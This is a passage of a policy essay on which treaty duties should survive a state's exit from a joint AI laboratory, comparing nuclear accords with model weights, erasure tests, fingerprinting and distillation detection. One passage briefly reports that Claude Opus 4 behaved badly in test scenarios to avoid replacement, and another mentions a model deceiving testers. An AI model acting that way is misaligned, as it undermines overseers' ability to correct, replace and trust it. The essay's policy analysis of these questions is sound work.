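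Permanent secrecy has drawbacks, however. Governments have to pay for vaults, clearances and guards for papers that may no longer matter, and staff take the rules less seriously when they cover trivial documents. An unlimited duty could also prevent an engineer of sixty from using ordinary professional skill, because she may be unable to tell whether an idea came from a secret briefing thirty years earlier or from her own work.

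The United States normally declassifies ordinary national-security records automatically after 25 years, with exceptions that include information useful for weapons of mass destruction. This rule does not apply to Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design.

The wording used by Britain and Portugal is probably the best starting point for governments, because it lets protection last only as long as the information is dangerous. It should also require the originator to review old information at set intervals. A fixed term makes more sense for an employee's general commercial knowledge, which might lose most of its value within five years.

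#### When the duty gives way

Private confidentiality contracts usually release a person from secrecy if the information becomes public, if the person discovers it independently, or if a court orders disclosure. Secrecy agreements between governments release the parties less readily.

The duty to protect classified information seldom ends when the information becomes public. The Mutual Defence Agreement defines "sensitive nuclear technology" as information "not available to the public", so information leaves that category once it is published. But the agreement's definition of classified information has no such condition and depends on the official marking. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees that the cables were still classified.

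That position looks absurd when anyone can read the document online, but a simple exception for public information would let a state escape its duty by leaking the secret. Commercial lawyers usually avoid this problem by excluding from the exception any information that became public through a breach. Governments could do the same, and could also treat an official release differently from an unconfirmed leak.

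An exception for independent discovery is partly unnecessary, because most of these agreements cover only what one side gave the other or what they produced together. If Australia worked out a reactor design with no help from its partners, the AUKUS conditions would not apply. Proving that the work was independent would be difficult once Australian engineers had seen the American design, and the agreement does not establish which side has the burden of proof.

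Domestic law can be stricter. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons design can be Restricted Data even if a private citizen worked it out. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

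The general agreements cover legal compulsion more fully. If a court or a legislative inquiry asks Britain for EU secrets, the EU–UK agreement requires Britain to inform the EU and take its views into account as far as possible. If British law then requires disclosure, Britain must still try to prevent the information from going any further. The agreement with Portugal also requires notice and consultation before the receiving government decides. Neither agreement gives the originator an absolute veto, because a government cannot safely promise that its courts will never order disclosure.

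### A promise to keep sharing

Secrecy only requires a government not to disclose information. A promise of continued access is much harder to preserve, as Britain discovered after the Second World War.

In September 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short memorandum on the atomic bomb project. Under its terms, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. Few American officials knew about the memorandum. The American copy went missing in the files of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", sounded related to ships, and the Americans had to ask Britain for a copy.

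When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, most of its members had never heard of the promise in the Hyde Park memorandum. The act imposed strict controls on nuclear information and barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It allowed international agreements that conflicted with its rules only if they were concluded after the act and approved by the Senate or Congress, and the memorandum met neither condition.

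Britain could have argued that a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, a rule now in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention. It would first have had to show that two leaders' initials on a private memorandum had created a treaty. Even with a favourable ruling, Britain would not have received the information, because any American official who handed it over risked prosecution.

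British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, brought much of their knowledge home, and this helped Britain test its own bomb in October 1952. Britain regained wide access to American weapons information only after Congress changed the law in 1954 and 1958, making the Mutual Defence Agreement possible.

Unlike the open-ended promise of 1944, the Mutual Defence Agreement as it now stands allows either government to give a year's notice to end its main commitment to exchange information. The rest of the agreement would remain in force, so both governments would still have to protect the secrets they had already received.

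## How AI model weights differ from nuclear material

Model weights are information, so a state leaving a joint laboratory can keep them as easily as Britain kept what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. But they are also a specific file with a known size and contents, which a survival clause could seemingly list, as the US–India clause lists reactor fuel.

That clause works because someone can count the fuel, notice when it is gone, and calculate how much plutonium the holder has made from it, and because the fuel and plutonium still matter when the agreement ends. Model weights meet these conditions much less well.

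### Copying

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, and the download would fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger version of its V4 model and 285 billion for the smaller. At the same size per parameter, those versions would take up about 890 and 160 gigabytes.

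In *Memory Wipes*, an article from the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey gives 400 gigabits per second as a common speed for data-centre links. At that speed, a link would carry a copy of Kimi K3's weights in about 31 seconds.

A holder that returns ten kilograms of plutonium to its supplier has ten kilograms less, but a former member that returns a drive of model weights to a joint laboratory may have as many usable copies as before. The laboratory can confirm that the file is genuine by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the hash of the original. However, the member could have made the drive from a copy it means to keep. A right of return therefore gives the laboratory another copy of weights it already has.

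*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy testing, treats any handover of weights as a release that nobody can withdraw, even when the recipient is a known partner. The provider can instead keep the weights and let the partner query the model. It can then limit the number of queries and what the answers reveal, whereas someone with the weights can run the model without limit and inspect its internals.

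The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on security devices for AI chips, suggests requiring encryption for any weights that leave the hardware. The laboratory could then make all of a member's copies useless by destroying the key, provided the member had never obtained the key or a readable copy. That depends on the security of the chips that decrypt the weights.

### Deletion

A state can easily sign a promise that it has deleted a file, so engineers have looked for a test that does not rely on its word. In a "proof of secure erasure", the inspector makes a machine fill its whole memory with numbers that are slow to calculate, then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had kept the weights would lack room for some of the numbers and could not recalculate them in time.

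The test works only if the processor cannot reconstruct the numbers before its reply is due. In the experiments that samdorey describes, the processor had one millisecond to reply, enough for about 40,900 of the necessary calculations, so the engineers used numbers that take at least 65,536 calculations to reconstruct. They estimate that wiping the working memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disk as well could take more than 24 hours, because the drive they tested slowed sharply once its fast cache was full.

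The operator has to wipe all its storage and memory at once, because otherwise it could move the weights from one disk to another ahead of the test. Less than a gibibyte per system is expected to remain unwiped, which is far too little to hold the weights of Kimi K3. Network switches also have memory, and engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Hardware attestation lets an inspector confirm that the same model ran on two occasions. A protected area of a chip calculates a hash of the model it is running and signs the result with a private key built into the chip, and the inspector compares the hashes from each occasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains this method and warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for states to rely on it against each other. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia's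 chips, in confidential-computing mode, can also overwrite their own memory when they release it, using signed commands that other software should not be able to alter.

More ambitious versions would cover a whole site. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. A laboratory that had run such a system from the start would have good evidence about whether weights had ever left the building, but installing it after a member has received a copy would be too late.

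None of these methods can prove that no undeclared copy exists. An erasure test covers only the machines the holder presents, and attestation covers only the chips that take part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* explicitly excludes undeclared computers elsewhere from its scope. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, calls it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

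Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with undeclared sites, but an enrichment plant needs a building, a power supply and centrifuges, while a hidden copy of a model needs only a storage drive. The state would need computers to use it, and the Oxford report points out that chips, unlike files, exist in a known and limited quantity. The more chips inspectors can account for, the less computing remains for secret work. Counting chips is the closest AI equivalent to accounting for uranium, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers proposals designed to detect thousands of chips running for months.

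People may be a better source of evidence, since a technician who made an extra copy of the weights could reveal it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work alongside the technical methods, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear because a small, loyal group might keep the secret.

### Derived models

A state that kept the weights would probably not leave them as they were. It could use any of three common methods to make a new model:

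- Fine-tuning, or further training, usually changes each number only slightly.
- Merging often takes a weighted average of the models' weights.
- Distillation, or training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, requires access to the teacher's answers but not to its weights.

Fine-tuned models are the easiest to trace. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of numbers from the same positions in two models, along with broader patterns in each layer. On a scale where 1 means the samples point in the same direction, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

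In a test on models whose makers had documented their parentage, the tool chose the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 scored models and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The paper's conclusion, "no errors at this scale", is fair for such a small test.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares more than 110 pairs of models by measuring the overall strength of the weights in each layer and how it rises and falls through each model. This method distinguished pairs with independent origins, pairs of different sizes from the same series, and pairs built on the same base.

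The models in the middle group belong to the same series, so they share a design and a training process but need not share any weights. If a former member of a joint laboratory used its recipe to train a new model from scratch, that model might resemble the laboratory's models in a similar way. But the experiment compared models from the same developer, so it does not establish that a recipe produces a recognisable resemblance when someone else uses it.

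Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. A developer can rearrange or transform weights without changing what the model does, which prevents direct comparison. Some broader patterns survive these changes, but Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool can withstand heavy retraining by someone determined to evade it. The tool also failed to match a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that even common modifications can hide a model's origin while preserving its main abilities.

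All these methods need the suspect model's weights, which a former member would be unlikely to hand over. Investigators who can see only the model's answers can look for behavior that it retains from the model it was derived from. *Stemma* (2026) maps how a model divides up a set of possible decisions, because the exact wording of its answers can change with its instructions. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the patterns behind a model's refusals of harmful requests. These patterns survive fine-tuning and merging, but an attack that removes the model's safety training can weaken them.

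#### Tracing distillation

A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights cannot show that it was distilled. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a suspect model predicts text written by each possible teacher, then subtracts how well an earlier version of the suspect predicts the same text. The subtraction corrects for text that every model predicts easily, which had made simpler tests unreliable.

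The team distilled 24 small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a separate trial, the true teacher stood out after the student had trained on just 32 examples.

Choosing the teacher from a line-up is easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. To decide that, the researchers had to set a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. They ran 76 tests on the 19 students, half of them with the true teacher left out of the line-up. With a threshold based on other students of the same teachers, the method was right in 63 tests. When the teacher was new to the method, it was right in only 46, and for five of the 19 students it wrongly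 identified another model as the teacher when the true one was absent. The method is therefore too unreliable to support an accusation against a government.

Accuracy in the line-up test also fell to zero when the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning it writes out first. A laboratory could supply its own model's reasoning, so this should be less of a problem for it than for an outside investigator. Unusual instructions to the teacher are harder to deal with. When the teacher had answered in a specialised format, the method identified it for two of four students, and a correction raised that to three. Rawat and colleagues left the case of students trained on several teachers for later work.

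*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) describes a test for distillation that does not require an earlier version of the suspect model. Chen and Du train comparison models, some on the teacher model's reasoning and others only on correct answers, and check which group the suspect resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2 per cent, but it was tried only on small models and with a single teacher.

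#### Shares in a merged model

Merging is the closest match to the mixing of uranium, where suppliers' conditions follow their shares of the input. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are samples of the parents' weights and *y* is the same sample from the merged model, then roughly

*y* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 1.

Anyone with the samples can solve for the three shares. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and got 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

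Using these figures to divide up obligations could be misleading, even though they look like a uranium account. The three parents of Monarch-7B were all fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, and their weights were still nearly identical to it. Yet the calculation gave Mistral-7B itself a share of about zero, because its contribution was already included in the other three. A proportional rule based on these numbers would leave the developer of the original model with almost nothing.

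The result also depends on which models the investigator considers as possible parents. When the calculation left out a model's true parent, it spread the shares among the model's more distant ancestors. A 36 per cent share of the weights need not mean 36 per cent of the ability to write code or design a pathogen.

There is no obvious way to calculate what percentage of a fine-tuned model comes from its parent. A short course of training can add a skill while hardly changing the weights, so a calculation based on the size of the change would attribute almost everything to the parent. For distillation, an investigator could count how much of the training text came from the teacher, but only if the developer had kept honest records. Fine-tuning, distillation and merging also leave the original models intact, whereas blending uranium uses up the separate batches.

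### Loss of value

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so it hardly decays during the life of a treaty. Model weights do not decay at all, but other developers come to build models that are just as capable.

One measure is how long a comparable model takes to become free to download. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. The delay seems longer for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six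 months on public tests. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the longer figure is the better guide.

These gaps would matter less to a joint laboratory that was far ahead of every company, and they would widen if the companies stopped publishing weights. A second measure, which does not depend on companies publishing weights, is how quickly better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the reduction at roughly a factor of three each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

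Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on computing to train a model. A rival that steals the weights on the first day avoids that bill. A rival that steals them *t* years later avoids only what the same ability would cost to train by then, which is $1 billion divided by *r*ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly factor. This is a rough measure of what protecting the weights is still worth:

| Time since training | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 6 a year |
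|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $250 million | $111 million | $28 million |
| 4 years | $63 million | $12 million | $0.8 million |
| 6 years | $16 million | $1.4 million | $21,000 |

On the middle estimate, the value halves about every seven and a half months, so protection is still worth a good deal after two years but fairly little after six. This estimate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would cut the bill to about $280,000 after two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked the trend by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing, and its estimates also varied widely.

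The value would fall faster if the calculation included falling chip prices and the improvements developers make to models after the main training. By an informal Anthropic estimate, those improvements add another factor of three a year.

Other omissions could make the bill too low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A rival with a small budget might therefore see its costs fall by much less than threefold each year. The bill also excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. If the laboratory had trained its model on secret military data, a rival might be unable to reproduce the model at any price.

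The table measures money, not harm. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous after six years, but keeping that copy secret achieves less because more people could train or download an equivalent. Old weights can also help an attacker look for weaknesses in newer models derived from them, so if the laboratory still used those models, it would have a reason to protect the old weights long after their training cost had become trivial.

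### Know-how

Only people who know the better methods can get the savings in the table, so the knowledge a departing member's engineers take home may be more valuable than the weights. Suppose the laboratory's unpublished methods are two years ahead of everyone else's. At a factor of three a year, the former member could train its next model with a ninth of the computing that outsiders need. It could use the same methods again for the model after that, while the old weights would fall further behind each year.

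This advantage also fades as others publish or rediscover the methods. But engineers can build on what they know, and they remember failed approaches, which developers seldom publish. Researchers have measured the fall in training costs many times, but estimates of how long an engineer's experience stays useful rest mostly on judgement.

*Verification for International AI Governance* says that computing hardware is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. It says that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible, and that controlling training methods would also require controls on personnel. It expects machines to do more of the work of developing AI. If they do, a copy of a leading model would contain some of the expertise needed to build its successor, and the distinction between weights and know-how would become less clear.

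Nuclear know-how lasts too, as Khan's centrifuge designs showed. But nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so a supplier that controls the material also limits what people can do with the knowledge. By contrast, AI engineers with enough chips and data can train new weights if they don't have the laboratory's.

| Property | Nuclear material | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|
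| Copying | Impossible; making more takes a reactor or an enrichment plant | Takes seconds or minutes and leaves the original in place |
| Return | Reduces what the holder has | Shows nothing about other copies |
| Proof of disposal | Inspectors can measure and seal declared material | Tests can show that a particular machine no longer holds the file |
| Undeclared stocks | Hard to rule out, but production needs large plants | Harder to rule out, because a drive is enough |
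| Tracing what the holder makes | Accounts follow produced material through each use | Good for ordinary fine-tuning, weak against disguise and for distillation |
| Shares in a mixture | Set by the quantities that went in | Calculable for some merges, with no agreed measure for fine-tuning or distillation |
| Loss of value | Negligible over the life of a treaty | Large within a few years |
| Know-how | Of limited use without the material | Enough to make new weights, given chips and data |

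## Which duties should outlive a joint AI laboratory

A state that leaves a joint AI laboratory can keep a perfect copy of the model weights, and its duties over that copy would be open to dispute under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. The founders therefore have to agree on exit terms at the start, while every member still wants something from the others.

As far as the public knows, no group of governments has founded a joint AI laboratory by treaty, so there is no working example to follow. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but Brundage's view in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* is that the biggest obstacle to real support is the lack of a detailed plan. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, objects that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model,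 which begins with an intergovernmental treaty.

### What the published designs offer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, heavily guarded facility, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The proposal sets no terms for a member state's withdrawal or the facility's closure, including what would happen to the model weights. A state that withdrew would probably also escape the proposal's ban on training large models at home, since the ban depends on membership.

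MAGIC would, however, vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. This may be the proposal's most useful provision for when a member leaves, because a member that never received the weights cannot take them with it.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought prefers a different precedent, the body that governments set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. They signed interim agreements quickly, replaced them with permanent ones in 1973, and privatised the organisation in 2001. Members had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. With the same right, a member of a joint AI laboratory could leave with a finished product, whereas an Intelsat member with satellite drawings still had to build and launch a satellite. Forethought leaves enforcement and the spread of dangerous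 technology to future work.

Forethought's later design, a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), protects the weights more carefully. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The organisation would own the models, encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The treaty is interim, with permanent terms to follow by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. It has no article on withdrawal or dissolution.

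That omission could cause trouble with the encryption. The plan suggests nine founders, so six would have to agree to open the models. If four left and kept their parts, the other five could no longer open their own models. If the laboratory closed, any six former members could open them, even if the other three objected. The founders could re-encrypt the weights each time a member left, but they would also have to destroy the old parts. Once four of the nine had destroyed theirs, the remaining five parts would be too few to open an old copy.

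*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a laboratory with two tracks. One would involve outside universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle work that needs tighter security. The two tracks would need different exit terms, because a secrecy duty cannot protect research that the laboratory has already published.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies with shareholders around the world, rather than a joint laboratory, develop AGI. A government could then leave by selling its shares, and it would not normally have the model weights.

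The most detailed exit terms come from a draft agreement to restrain AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let a state withdraw on twelve months' notice. During those months, the state would have to give up or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. After leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions", which could include military strikes, if it tried to build superintelligence.

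Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond the precedents they found. Their best idea is to make duties fall due before the exit, so that the duties do not have to survive it. The strikes have a weaker legal basis. A state that had left would no longer be bound by its consent to them, so the other states would have to rely on the general law of self-defence, under which pre-emptive force is highly controversial.

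The withdrawal article does not mention weights, although a lawyer might argue that they count as "ASI-enabling assets". According to the commentary, nobody can stop people from using weights that a developer has openly released, but governments could still prevent large modifications, which need many chips. A laboratory founded by a few allies could hardly ask a departing member to surrender all its chips, so it would need terms for the weights.

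*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable agreements end, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit rules concern a single state that wants to leave. For an agreement limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A member could then respond if an outsider began to catch up.

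In a joint laboratory, if the treaty requires members to meet all their obligations until the exit date, a member that has given notice will keep receiving new models for months. From the day a member gives notice, the founders should stop sending it weights and unpublished methods, and stop charging it for new training runs.

### Eight duties and four tests

None of these designs works out which duties should continue after an exit. The terms below are inferences from the nuclear agreements and from what engineers can check, and no government has adopted them. Four questions help to decide whether a duty is worth keeping:

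1. Could a breach still do harm after the state has left?
2. Could anyone detect a breach?
3. Could the state bear the burden?
4. Would states join the laboratory without this duty?

A "match" in the table is a model that anyone can download and that does at least as well as the laboratory's model on tests of dangerous skills. Each state would owe these duties to every other current or former member, and to a custodian that takes over the laboratory's role if it closes.

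| Duty | When it starts | Who owes it | When it ends | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer or publication | On receiving weights | Every state that received them | When a public model matches | Watch for leaks and examine published models |
| Minimum security | On receiving weights | Every state that keeps a copy | At a match, or after deletion | Outside audits of declared sites |
| Barred uses | On first access | Every past and present member | No end date | Intelligence and whistleblowers |
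| The same limits on derived models | When the state makes the model | The state that made it | When a public model matches the original | Training records and comparison of weights |
| Deletion | At exit or closure, if the state chooses it or has seriously breached the terms | The state, or the laboratory for its own copies | When the declared copies are gone | Erasure tests on declared machines |
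| Inspection | At exit, then on credible evidence | Every state with a covered copy, or credibly suspected of having one | When no covered model remains | A refusal is visible |
| Secrecy of training methods | On learning them | States and their staff | Three years after exit or closure, or on authorised publication | Interviews and documents |
| Notice of theft or danger | On discovery | Every state with a copy, and the custodian | When no covered copy remains | Compare later leaks with earlier reports |

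### Transfer and security

A ban on transferring or publishing the weights passes all four tests more easily than any other duty. Publishing them once could give everyone the model, whether or not the state responsible was still a member. Investigators would have a fair chance of recognising published weights, though a secret transfer to an ally would be much harder to find. The burden is light because the state only has to refrain from acting. Without the ban, few governments would want to join, because any member could leave and give the weights to their rivals.

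A duty to maintain minimum security is more demanding, because a state needs guarded buildings, vetted staff and protected computers, and outside auditors have to see enough of these to judge them. But a promise not to transfer the weights is worth little if a thief can easily take them.

Both duties need an end point, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a good example of one. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter (2025)* requires a company to protect a model until the company has published the weights for download or securely deleted them. It exempts models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. According to the European Commission, the chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary but thinks it may indicate what governments elsewhere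 will come to expect.

The code is useful evidence because its security duty has no fixed term and depends on the file and on what rivals have published. Founders would have to change it in two ways. First, a company may end its own duty by publishing its own model, but a former member must not be able to end its duty by leaking a joint one. Only an authorised release or an independently developed public model should end the duty. Second, the comparison with published models should cover dangerous skills separately, because a laboratory model could fall behind in general ability and still be the best at finding weaknesses in software.

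Even after a match, the custodian should be able to extend the two duties for a limited time, if it gives reasons, to protect newer models built on the old weights.

The match rule also largely resolves the objection that permanent limits deter members. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and governments are right to hesitate before making a permanent promise. If the laboratory is only slightly ahead of the companies, the limits might last about a year. They would last longer if the laboratory had a long lead, but losing its weights would also be more dangerous.

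### Barred uses

Nuclear suppliers often forbid all military use. The same ban would be too broad for a general-purpose AI model, which an army might use for translation or payroll, and few governments would accept it for every model they later derived from it. A more realistic ban could cover only weapons designed to cause mass casualties and attacks on another member's power, water or health systems.

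Forethought's draft lists different duties. Countries outside the project that keep to its rules would receive commitments not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. The draft does not provide for these commitments to last after a member leaves. Extending them would be worth trying, but governments would disagree about whether spying violates sovereignty.

A narrow list of duties can last indefinitely because it places almost no burden on a law-abiding state. Some of these duties would repeat existing ones. The Biological Weapons Convention already has 189 parties, according to Finke, so most states would still be bound not to make biological weapons if the laboratory's treaty ended.

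The ban would be hard to enforce because a military laboratory could run a model for years without outsiders knowing. But if a leak or a defector exposed a breach, the other states would have a clear legal ground for sanctions, and engineers would know exactly what work to refuse. States might join a laboratory without this duty if the other members were close allies, but probably not if they were rivals.

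### Derived models

A derived model needs the same protection as the original. If the limits covered only the original files, a state could train the model for another day and publish the result. Uranium accounts divide obligations by share, but there is no agreed way to measure the laboratory's share of a fine-tuned model. A simpler rule would cover the whole of any model whose developers started from the laboratory's weights or merged them into it.

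The objection that surviving duties favour states already ahead is strongest against this rule. The rule could heavily burden a state that had no strong models of its own when it joined, because its hospitals, tax office and universities might all use models descended from the laboratory's. A richer member could return to its own companies' models.

To reduce the unfairness, the founders should have the limits end when a public model matches the one the laboratory supplied, even if the departing state has since improved its copy. Suppose the state's engineers make the model twice as good at medical diagnosis. If the limits lasted until a public model matched the improved version, the state would stay bound for longer because its own engineers had done good work.

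Models trained only on the laboratory's outputs are a harder case, because tests for this kind of copying are unreliable. A ban during membership is reasonable, because the laboratory controls access and can log the questions members ask. A state that leaves should have to declare any such models it made as a member, and the limits should cover those models. A wider duty would lead to accusations that neither side could prove or disprove.

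### Delete, return or preserve

Neither returning the weights nor deleting them rules out a hidden copy, but deletion at least clears the machines that the state declares.

Compulsory deletion would burden a member that had paid for the model and built public services on it. The deletion would also have to cover fine-tuned versions, because their weights are nearly identical to the original's. A member that leaves lawfully should be able to either delete the model and its derivatives or keep them and stay bound by the other duties. A member that has seriously breached the terms should have to delete everything, much as AUKUS lets the other governments demand return or destruction after a breach.

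A state that says it has deleted its copy of a model could be allowed to stop paying for security audits of that copy. The ban on transferring the model should still apply until a publicly available model matches its capabilities. Otherwise, a state could falsely declare that it had deleted its copy and then legally pass on a hidden one.

Some developers have good reasons to keep old weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving every model it has released publicly or used significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants researchers to be able to study old models, and some users value particular ones. It also reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 behaved badly when it had no other way to avoid replacement. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests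 that matter morally. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

This pledge could conflict in practice with a duty to delete, because under Forethought's design, companies such as Anthropic would be hired to build the models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete. A treaty between governments would not normally bind the company directly, so a member would have to put the requirement into national law or the company's contract.

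Another reason for a joint laboratory to preserve its weights is that investigators could not compare a suspicious new model with the original if every copy disappeared. The custodian should keep one encrypted copy of each covered model, offline and split among several places. This would also serve future research, and a model's possible interests, without leaving every former member with a copy. Someone would have to guard the copy, and thieves would know it exists, so the custodian should review every few years whether keeping it is still worth the risk.

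### Inspection

A limited right of inspection is more likely to survive politically than routine inspection of a departed member, which would be expensive and unpopular and could still miss a hidden copy. Under the limited right, inspectors would check declared copies and deletions at exit, audit the security of whatever the state keeps, and return for a special inspection only if they had credible evidence of a breach.

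Scher and colleagues offer a starting point for the special inspections. Under their proposal, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could use the procedure at most twenty times a year in any one country. The agreement's leading members would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake for a laboratory of three or four states, because one government friendly to the suspected state could block the inspection. A majority should be enough, with the suspected state excluded from the vote.

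The surviving terms should also list the visas, immunities and access that inspectors need, since these could otherwise end with the treaty.

States that trust one another might join without special inspections. Rival powers probably would not join without them, but they would also be the least willing to admit inspectors to a military data centre, so the founders may have to accept a weaker right to inspect than they would like.

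### Training methods and safety findings

A duty of secrecy passes the first test because unpublished training methods can remain useful longer than old weights. It does badly on the second and third because nobody can easily separate a method learned at the laboratory from an engineer's general skill. There is still good reason to have some duty of secrecy, since a member that expected its partners to publish everything on leaving might keep its best methods out of the laboratory.

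Keeping ordinary methods secret for three years gives the remaining members time to benefit from their work without binding a researcher for a whole career, though the exact number is a judgement. A short list of unusually dangerous methods could stay secret for longer if the custodian reviewed it regularly.

The duty should forbid disclosure to outsiders, but not all use at home. A permanent non-compete clause like the one in MAGIC would be especially hard on a small country, which might lose most of its leading AI researchers if it left. The clause could also discourage the best people from joining.

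The surviving duty of secrecy must not be used to hide dangers. A laboratory might learn that its model deceives testers or can help someone make a pathogen, and a government embarrassed by the finding could invoke the duty to suppress it. Scher and colleagues would void any contract term that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a violation or a serious risk of human extinction. Their technical body could also give details of its model tests to governments or the public if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce that risk.

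The founders could require warnings about dangers less severe than extinction. Every state with a copy of the laboratory's model should learn of a serious flaw, because models derived from that copy may share it. The public needs to know that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but the exact instructions for exploiting it may have to stay secret. The duty to warn would take priority over secrecy wherever the two conflict.

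### Notice of theft

Warning other states promptly of a theft lets them change passwords, restrict access and look for attacks that use the stolen model. Giving the warning takes little effort, and the duty is needed for as long as anyone has a covered copy. States might join the laboratory without a notice duty, but they would have little reason to object to one.

A government that reports a theft may also be admitting poor security, so the treaty should reduce its liability if it reports quickly and treat concealment as a separate breach. Scher and colleagues would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern about compliance and five days to explain. A state could likewise have 36 hours to give a first warning of a theft and five days to give a fuller account. Nobody can reliably detect a theft that the victim conceals, but the concealment may come to light if the model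 later appears elsewhere.

### A clause, a protocol or a criminal law

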